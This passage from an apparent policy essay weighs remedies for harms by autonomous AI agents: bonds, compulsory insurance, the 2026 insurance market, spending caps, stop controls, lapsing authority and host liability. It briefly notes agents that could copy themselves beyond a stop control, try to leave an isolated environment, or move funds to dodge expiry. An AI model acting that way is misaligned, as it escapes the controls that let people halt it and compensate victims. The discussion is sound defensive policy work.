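The test is a formula, $\phi(T;\theta)$, where $T$ is the record of the agent's actions and $\theta$ represents settings such as the list of permitted recipients. It can check a promise like "never send more than $1,000 to a new address", but no simple formula can determine whether a post breaks a promise to "never mislead the public". The scheme also protects only an agent's users, and nobody had promised the 500 victims anything. Even if it covered them, a $400,000 reserve would pay only 100 claims of $4,000 each. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) also proposes using smart contracts to settle claims over agents' side effects.

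A stake compensates victims only if they receive it. People who help run Ethereum lock up ether and lose some of it if they break certain rules, but the network destroys most of what they lose. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could forfeit computing credits, payments held in escrow or their reputation, and leaves the detailed design to future work. Xu also wants agents to use their reputation as collateral. The threat of losing its reputation might deter an agent, but the loss wouldn't repay anybody, and the agent could start again with a new key.

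If the developer could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking up a $2 million stake would cost $100,000 a year even if nothing went wrong. A stake of a little over $600,000, on top of the wallet's $400,000, would be enough to make care worthwhile in the example above, but victims would still lose half their money. Whatever the stake's size, the smart contract should be able to pay out on a court's order as well as an arbiter's decision, so that strangers who never agreed to the arbiter can also claim.

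### Compulsory insurance

With insurance, nobody has to lock up $2 million. Under the usual rule, as Shavell describes it, the assets a person has left after paying the premium $\pi$, plus the insurance cover $c$, must reach a required amount $z$:

$$A - \pi + c \geq z$$

To meet a requirement of $2 million, a careful developer with $400,000 would need about $1.68 million of cover. At a price that exactly matched the risk, that cover would cost about $84,000, while a careless developer would pay about $178,000 for slightly more. Including the cost of care, the premium and the expected loss of its remaining assets, the developer's expected costs are now $150,000 with care and $200,000 without it. Bearing these costs also gives the developer a good reason not to launch an agent that would earn less than these costs.

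Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it can't, every developer pays the premium for a careless one and has fewer assets left to lose. Taking care would then save a developer only about $11,000, compared with $20,000 without insurance. Compulsory insurance could therefore make agents more dangerous if insurers can't observe how people run them.

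Li's actuarial analysis, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, identifies thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour as the main obstacles to pricing insurance for agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to estimate losses using an agent's recorded behaviour, its operating setting and its customers' exposure. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance may encourage carelessness unless liability depends on factors such as verified constraints on the agent.

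Motor insurance is the best precedent, partly because it deals with defendants who can't be found as well as those who can't pay. Shavell's earlier paper mentions a New Jersey fund that motor insurers contribute to, for accident victims who can't collect what a court has awarded them. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by drivers who can't be traced. A similar fund could pay the victims of an anonymous deployer. But honest developers would have to finance it, and fraud would be a serious problem, since someone could launch an anonymous agent, have it rob their own second wallet and claim for the loss.

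Victims also need a right to claim directly from the insurer, or they may have to find and sue the deployer first. A 2018 British law gives them this right for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss.

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damaged property or for serious non-material harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The European Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept liability based on fault, but later withdrew it.

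### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Compulsory insurance is practical only if insurers will sell it, and in 2026 they were both adding cover for AI and removing it. In January, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they define generative AI as any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That definition would cover the language model in almost any agent.

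The AI exclusions are optional, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). They remove cover from general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer saw insurers increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many would use them.

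The 500 victims would lose little from these exclusions, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss. A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley would matter more to them. It removes cover for using or developing AI from directors' and officers' insurance and professional liability insurance, the policies most likely to pay for financial losses.

Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually cover only losses from a security event, such as a break-in, so they may not cover a loss that an agent causes using access its owner gave it. Some insurers are also discussing whether to exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once. These losses are hard to insure because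 insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

Other insurers have created policies specifically for AI. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized American businesses, will sell one from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated by an attacker, among other cases. It can cover money the business lost through a bad transaction, as well as outsiders' claims for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The published list, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include outsiders' trading losses.

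*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's own examples, in which a bookkeeping agent files tax returns with outdated rates and the firm's clients sue it after receiving penalties. Those victims are customers, though. Cowbell sets its terms partly by how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them. A developer who had sealed an agent's key and left it to run unsupervised would do badly on all three.

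The policy is "non-admitted", meaning state regulators haven't approved its terms and a state guarantee fund usually won't pay if the insurer fails. The start-up Harbor plans to work more like the watchful insurer in Shavell's model. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk itself.

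If a legislature required insurance for strangers' financial losses today, very few insurers might be willing to sell it. The legislature could require a small amount of coverage at first and raise it as insurers collected data on claims.

### Spending caps

European banks can let customers make contactless card payments of up to €50 each without a PIN, but have to ask for one after either five payments or €150 in total. The cap on total spending stops a thief from making hundreds of small payments, and an agent's wallet would need one for the same reason.

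*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* would give agents higher budgets as they passed stricter audits. Wagman wants users' instructions to include conditions, such as asking before buying anything nonrefundable, as well as price limits.

Caps protect owners much better than they protect strangers. A limit on the value of each transfer would have prevented most of the loss from Lobstar Wilde's wallet, but it would not have stopped the trading agent, which did its damage with a free post on X. A limit on how much of any one token that agent could hold would have helped more, because it would have gained less from pushing up the price. Caps also apply to a wallet rather than to the agent, so an agent may be able to avoid them by opening a second wallet.

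### A stop control held by a named person

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop the software, and the firm lost more than $460 million. European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

A law could require an agent's sponsor to name a person who holds a stop control and tests it regularly. A court could then direct an order to that person, who couldn't reply that the agent was beyond their control. The technology for controlling agents is improving. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA system from September 2026 that confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine it if it tries to leave.

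A single stop control may not reach copies that an agent has made elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research by Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, a stop control needs to be in place before an agent can copy itself.

A thief can get in through a control meant for the owner, as one did through AIXBT's dashboard. The holder of a stop control should therefore be able to halt payments but not make them. A thief who gained access to the stop control could still cause trouble by halting the agent, but couldn't use it to steal the agent's money.

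### Authority that lapses

A stop control is useless if its holder has died or lost interest. The solution is to make the agent's authority to spend expire unless a person renews it. Trains have used this principle for more than a century. The brakes come on if the driver releases a pedal or handle.

Smart contracts and key-management services can stop signing after a set date. If the trading agent had needed a monthly renewal, and its developer had abandoned it a year before the false post, the agent would have lost access to its wallet about eleven months before anyone was hurt. It might still have been able to post, so the agent's hosting and social media access should expire at the same time as its wallet access.

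If the key stops working when the agent's authority lapses, nobody can collect the $150,000 in ether. The wallet's smart contract could instead release the balance to a trustee, whom a court could order to pay the victims. An agent might try to move its money to another wallet before the deadline, which is a good reason to combine expiry dates with caps.

The system fails if renewal no longer requires anyone's attention. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The brakes were meant to come on if he released a pedal, but the weight of his body could hold it down. They didn't come on, and seven people died when the train derailed. A developer could defeat a monthly renewal more easily, by writing a script to click the button. Renewal should require something a script can't easily provide, such as a fresh identity check or proof that the insurance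 is still in force.

### Making hosts and wallet companies check

Anonymous deployers can ignore all these rules unless somebody refuses to serve them. Blycha and colleagues suggest making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, and advise organisations to admit only registered agents. Finance has a precedent in the United States, where since 2011 brokers that give customers direct access to stock exchanges have had to run their own risk checks on those customers' orders.

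A legislature could also rely on liability instead of inspections. Wagman describes how the card industry persuaded businesses to adopt chip cards by making whichever side hadn't adopted them pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. Similarly, a hosting or wallet company that served an agent without a registered sponsor could owe victims whatever the missing sponsor's insurance should have paid. Wagman doubts that the industry will write such rules itself, since every company would prefer somebody else to bear the loss.

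The duty would miss agents that hold their own keys and rent computing from decentralised networks or from companies in countries that don't impose it. Hosts may also have trouble telling whether a customer's program is an agent with a wallet, and could respond by demanding identification from everyone. Limiting the duty to services that sign payments for agents, and to hosts that know they are running an agent, would protect more people's privacy but make evasion easier. Even with these gaps, an agent that had to avoid every company under the duty would have more trouble getting good models, cheap computing and ordinary customers.

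### How the main designs compare

No country appears to require the combination in the last row of the table yet, in which the agent has a registered sponsor, insurance that strangers can claim on directly, a stop control with a named holder, and authority that lapses unless the sponsor renews it. The two rows on DAO forms follow Wyoming's statutes.

| Design | Can someone be identified? | Served? | Ordered to stop the agent? | Made to pay? | Replaced if they vanish? |
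|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agent | Only by tracing its deployer or operator | Only once traced | Only if someone kept control | Only from that person's assets and any of the wallet's contents that a court can reach | No |
| DAO company | Yes for the company, not always for its members | Yes, through its registered agent | Yes, if the members can control the software | Only from the company's assets | Partly: a court can dissolve the company, but nobody has to take over the agent |
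| DUNA | Partly: members may be known only by wallet addresses | Easily only if it appointed someone to accept papers | Yes, if the members can control the software | Only from the association's assets | Partly: members can choose a new administrator but don't have to |
| Memberless company | Yes for the company, but no human may be behind it | Yes, while it keeps a registered agent | No, except through its host | Only from company assets that someone can move | Partly: a court may appoint a receiver, who may lack the key |
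| Sponsored, insured agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless copies have escaped | Yes, up to the insurance limit, then from the sponsor's assets | Yes: the agent's authority lapses until a new sponsor signs |
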